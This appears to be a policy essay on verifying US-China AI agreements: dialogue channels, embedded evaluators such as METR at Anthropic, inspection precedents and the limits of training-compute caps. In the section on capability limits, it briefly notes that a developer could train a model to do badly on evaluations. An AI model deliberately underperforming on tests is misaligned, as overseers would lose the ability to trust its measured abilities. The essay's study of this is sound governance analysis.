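American and Chinese officials agreed in 2026 to talk about AI but have announced nothing about inspections. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Beijing announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

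Both governments went further at a summit in Washington later that month. They announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official text from each government, and neither passage mentions verification.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China AI dialogue had been set up to protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The channel would let either side quickly warn the other about a serious incident. It could later carry questions about a suspicious data center, but a government could answer them without admitting inspectors.

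Researchers outside government have been more ambitious. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by Shih and colleagues on November 24, has American, European and Chinese authors. It discusses how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and describes three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Audits and inspections presumably belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second, and network taps or modified chips to the third. A combination would suit two governments that distrust each other, since proofs require less access than inspections, and inspectors can look for what the prover left out.

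The paper also considers how both countries could develop verification tools that each would trust. It cautions that some methods are more mature than others and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry. The collaboration behind the paper shows that specialists from both countries can agree on an agenda, but getting two security services to agree on an inspection visit is much harder.

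Other Chinese experts favor technical checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary published by Tsinghua University, Dong points to cryptographic proofs as one way to check developers' claims. In Washington, the think tank IFP recommends using the official dialogue to prepare verification measures. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a more limited start, in which the two countries share information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities.

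### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some American companies have begun to give outsiders access. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to its own employees'. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The third step of his plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance can be verified.

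By November, Amodei wanted a federal law to include embedded evaluators, along with four other principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, so the evaluators would verify a slowdown rather than a ban.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but one of the models involved was indeed unreleased.

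Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In the first results, published on November 5 as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But they also disagreed publicly with the company, because they thought the models might already have crossed its early warning threshold.

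Inspectors could not publish most of the reasons for their findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. That may satisfy readers who trust METR, but a Chinese official would have to take the word of an American nonprofit working in an American company's office. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists compute and training information among the things the company can't share publicly, and checking a compute limit would depend on that information.

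The arrangement is also voluntary, as is the accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

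### From domestic to international inspection

Domestic inspection could still prepare the way for international inspection. A rival government won't get a reliable count of a company's chips if the company's own government can't. Under nuclear safeguards, each country runs its own system of accounting for nuclear material, and the IAEA checks it independently. American evaluators could similarly work out which logs to keep, where to place meters and how to handle secrets before foreign inspectors arrived.

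*Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail in China, suggests that the country's nuclear regulators, who work alongside IAEA inspectors, could offer a precedent for AI. The precedent is weak for a ban because China chooses which civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect. Chinese agencies have shown that they can host foreign inspectors, but not that they would admit them to a site where they might find a violation.

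States might be more willing to accept inspections if they got something in return. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the nuclear and chemical inspectorates also support peaceful uses of the technology they police. Access to AI could persuade countries without frontier developers to join. The United States and China already have their own AI, so the main benefit to each would be the limit on the other.

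A pilot exchange would provide better evidence than any of these comparisons. Each government could open one commercial data center to the other's inspectors for a year, starting with old models and invented customer data. The host would plant some violations for the inspectors to find, and both governments' security services would try to extract secrets through the inspection equipment. If the inspectors found nearly all the violations and neither service learned anything valuable, it would be much harder to argue that inspections reveal too much. A government's refusal to hold even this trial would also be evidence about whether it would accept inspections.

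### What happens after a violation

When IAEA inspectors find a serious breach, the agency's board of 35 countries decides whether to report it to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block the response. The board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, three years after the exiles revealed Natanz, and the Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach again, and Israel began bombing its nuclear facilities the next day without waiting for the Council.

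A four-year delay would be too long when a training run takes 29 days. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists how to handle violations and respond proportionately as questions for future work. An executive council such as the one Scher and colleagues propose would have the same weakness as the Security Council if the accused government could block its decisions. In an agreement between only two countries, each would judge the evidence itself, and its most credible threat would be to resume its own training.

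Governments could save time by agreeing in advance on the first steps after a suspected violation. An unexplained gap in the records might trigger a question through the incident channel and a visit within two days. If the host refused the visit, the suspected cluster would have to shut down until inspectors had seen it. None of these steps would require proof of guilt. At $3 an hour for each chip, closing a site with 100,000 H100s for a week would cost about $50 million, which the governments could cover through a common fund if the suspicion turned out to be false.

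Satellites or power meters could confirm the shutdown of a known site. If the host also refused to shut the site down, the other government would have to choose, before the training run finished, between sanctions, a return to the race and an attack.

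## Would a cap on computing power still limit what AI can do?

AI models could keep getting more capable even if inspectors confirmed that every training run in the world stayed below the limit. A cap restricts only the compute used in training. Developers could still find methods that need less compute, do more reinforcement learning, run finished models longer on each problem, or train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A simple FLOP limit would allow much of this, and some of it wouldn't look like training.

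### Better methods need less compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Despite the name, this includes gains from better training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance of a true rate between twofold and 50-fold.

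MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls, using the models that reached each level with the least compute. The median estimate across levels is a 16-fold drop per year, and an average that gives some levels more weight is 60-fold.

If the compute needed to train an AI with a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a cap that starts at 10^25 FLOP must fall to 10^25 ÷ r^t FLOP after t years to keep preventing that ability.

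| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit after two years | H100s that could reach it in 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,100 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10^23 FLOP | 100 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's weighted average) | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 3 |

At the tenfold rate, it would take less than three years before 16 H100s could do the job in 29 days, compared with nearly six years at the threefold rate assumed in the earlier example. Even Scher and colleagues' proposal would not monitor so few chips.

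A cap might slow progress because some methods help more in larger runs. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which switching from an older design to the Transformer, which modern language models use, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If runs stopped growing, developers would miss out on further reductions of this kind.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, held scale fixed and trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains made training 44 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. But their largest runs were a million times smaller than a limit of 10^25 FLOP would allow, and they left out post-training.

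Results from Magic, a small AI company, suggest that methods can improve quickly without very large training runs. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting text, trained with about one-fiftieth of the compute. DeepSeek's run took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and Magic's took 1.6 × 10^23, so Scher and colleagues' limit would have banned the first and allowed the second. Magic made its training about 500 times as efficient between late 2024 and September 2026, and none of the main runs it lists exceeded 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Some of that gain was catching up, since Magic's early methods were worse than its rivals'.

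A verifier would see Magic's run as training and could count its FLOP correctly. The count just wouldn't show how capable the model was.

### The jump in OpenAI's pretraining results

Progress may have sped up in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models and proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

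*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token was rising by 2% a year before the change and by 17% a year after it.

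These figures don't show why the loss fell. If the main cause was more compute, a cap would have prevented much of the improvement. If it was better methods, a fixed cap would become outdated faster than the older estimates imply. The LessWrong commenter gw thinks that two years of delayed pretraining research arrived at once, while OpenAI was also catching up on scale (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). That would make the jump a poor basis for predicting the next few years.

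Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the break is an artifact of the measurement. The post doubts this but notes that OpenAI tested on a small set of text. Two broader indices of ability show no such break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that, to explain the difference, METR's researchers have suggested that models vary in how well they use extra output.

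### Reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o3 has a capability score of 149, against 127 for GPT-4o, although the two were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. A rule that covered only pretraining would not have distinguished between the two models.

The draft treaties count reinforcement learning as training, but most of the compute it uses can go to inference. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Its network used four times as much compute for inference, to generate attempts at tasks, as it did to update the model, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A verifier who recognized only the updates as training would have missed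 80% of the compute.

Reinforcement learning can also achieve a lot with very little compute. One of Magic's models passed 90% on a hard high school mathematics contest after reinforcement learning that used about 0.2% of its pretraining compute:

0.002 × (1.63 × 10^24) ≈ 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP

Scher and colleagues' separate limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, is about 30 times higher. It would not have stopped this.

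A post-training limit might, however, restrict work on long, difficult tasks, provided it counted the generated attempts as well as the updates. As Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out, a model may write a million tokens on one attempt and get only a success-or-failure signal, which carries at most one bit of information. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, generating one such attempt and training on it takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow about 340,000 attempts.

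### More computing at the time of use

A developer can also let the model work for longer without changing it. In METR's tests, o3 could use about 16 million tokens on each task, and it succeeded half the time on tasks that take people an hour and a half. For a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, processing 16 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, a tiny fraction of any proposed training limit.

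*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the number of operations a finished model needs to get a given result is also falling, by about threefold a year. At that rate, the same chips could do nine times as much work in two years, even if nobody trained a new model or bought new chips.

A verifier would correctly classify all of this as inference, because no parameter changes. Caputo (2025) objected early on, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that the laws governments were writing largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. Governments could limit inference too, but that would ration the services that most proposals are meant to preserve.

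### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation lets a small model acquire abilities that would take a lot of computing power to train directly. In January 2025 DeepSeek compared two versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model on a mathematics contest. The one trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47%, and the one trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model scored 73%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and DeepSeek used each one twice, the second version's extra training would have taken only about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

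A verifier would see a small training run, below the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring. The larger model's role in producing the training data would look like ordinary inference. Aguirre's rule of adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total would close this gap in theory, but to apply it, inspectors would have to know where the training data came from.

Distillation mostly spreads existing abilities, so it does less to advance the frontier. It matters most if someone has a strong model from before the cap or trains one in secret. Some developers also see drawbacks in it. Microsoft AI (2026) says imitated intelligence is quicker to acquire but harder to steer, though this is a design principle, not a measurement.

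Distillation is also a reason to expect slower algorithmic progress under a cap. Some of the past fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability probably came from small models learning from ever-stronger ones, and an effective cap would stop the supply of stronger models.

### Training spread over many sites

Splitting a training run across distant sites makes its compute harder to find but doesn't reduce the amount it needs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from volunteers who pool chips over the internet. Companies have already trained several frontier models across more than one data center.

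Volunteers have much slower connections, so they usually rely on DiLoCo or similar methods, in which sites exchange results only occasionally. This reduces traffic but wastes some compute. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as losing a third of the compute. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as one site to get the same result.

In one of the largest completed runs, about 20 groups with eight Nvidia B200 chips each trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 1.1 trillion tokens, according to Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*. By the 6 × N × D rule, that took

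6 × (7.2 × 10^10) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The resulting model is roughly as good as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The largest run for which Epoch AI has an estimate, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times more. The computing power used in internet training has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, and Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts they will, because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A network as powerful as Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

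Volunteer projects recruit in public, so a verifier would probably notice them, but a government could use the same methods in secret. Fifty clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to be exempt from Scher and colleagues' monitoring rule, could together perform 10^25 FLOP in a year. Reaching a limit of 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take about 5,000 such clusters, which would be much harder to hide.

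### Ways to tighten the cap

**One option is to lower the threshold every year.** The agreement Scher and colleagues propose would let members change its thresholds after it takes effect. But nobody knows whether the right reduction is threefold or 60-fold a year, and each cut brings more harmless projects under the rules and more small sites under inspection.

A separate limit on post-training would have to be low enough to catch efficient reinforcement learning, perhaps 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP. Many ordinary businesses that adapt models to their own needs would then have to ask for approval. Inspectors would also have to work out which inference was producing training data.

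**Restricting research** is the only remedy aimed directly at better methods, and it is the hardest to verify. Compute accounting may help a little. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a review of past advances found that the biggest ones took a lot of compute to develop and test, so inspectors might notice experiments of that size. But Patel and Han's results imply that a ban would also have to cover much of the work of collecting and cleaning data, which many people do for other reasons. A ban would also stop research that could make AI safer or cheaper.

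Pachocki suggests limiting models' measured ability, using loss and other measurements. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit wouldn't go out of date when methods improved. Measuring loss is a form of inference, so inspectors could confirm a result by repeating the measurement on a secret set of text.

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their loss scores hard to compare, although Magic avoids this by measuring loss per byte. A bigger problem is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Tests of finished models would cover reinforcement learning, but they come after a dangerous model already exists, and a developer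 could train the model to do badly on them. Developers can forecast loss from smaller runs, so a rule could at least require a forecast before a large run starts.

### How much time a leaky cap buys

Supporters of a cap can accept most of this and still want one, because slower AI development leaves more time for safety research and negotiation. Suppose the best models today took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a cap stops anyone from training above a lower limit. Developers could make a better model only once their methods had improved enough to make up the difference. The table shows how long that would take.

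| Limit | Methods improve 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 5.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 11 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | no immediate delay | no immediate delay | no immediate delay |

Progress would also be slower from then on. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and a cap would remove that growth. With methods improving tenfold a year, a year's worth of today's progress would take

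1 + (ln 5 ÷ ln 10) ≈ 1.7 years

At threefold it would take two and a half years, and at 60-fold about 17 months.

These delays would be longer if a cap also slowed research, and shorter if AI systems did more of the research. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. Reinforcement learning and using more computing power when running a model would also shorten the delays. Lifland warns that developers could apply all their saved improvements at once when the cap ended.

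A delay of two or three years is very useful to someone who expects to use it well, but it is far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think might be needed. Their treaty depends on the research ban to achieve a delay that long.

### What would narrow the disagreement

The most useful measurement would be how fast AI improves with a fixed amount of compute. Every six months, independent teams could train the best models they can with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, without learning from stronger models. If the compute needed for a given ability fell only twofold a year, a limit of 10^25 FLOP would hold back the frontier for more than five years. If it fell tenfold or more a year, the limit would have to be cut sharply every year.

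These teams wouldn't have the leading companies' unpublished methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks AI companies to publish data on how much their methods improve, since some help much more in large runs. OpenAI could also publish how much compute went into each point on its loss curve, which would show how much of the 2026 improvement a cap would have stopped.

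For reinforcement learning, companies would need to report the compute spent on generating attempts separately from the compute spent on updating the model, and report how much the model's ability improved. A distillation trial could train identical small models on the same compute budget, with and without a stronger teacher. If the teacher cut the compute needed by a factor of 100, a verifier would have to trace training data as carefully as chips.
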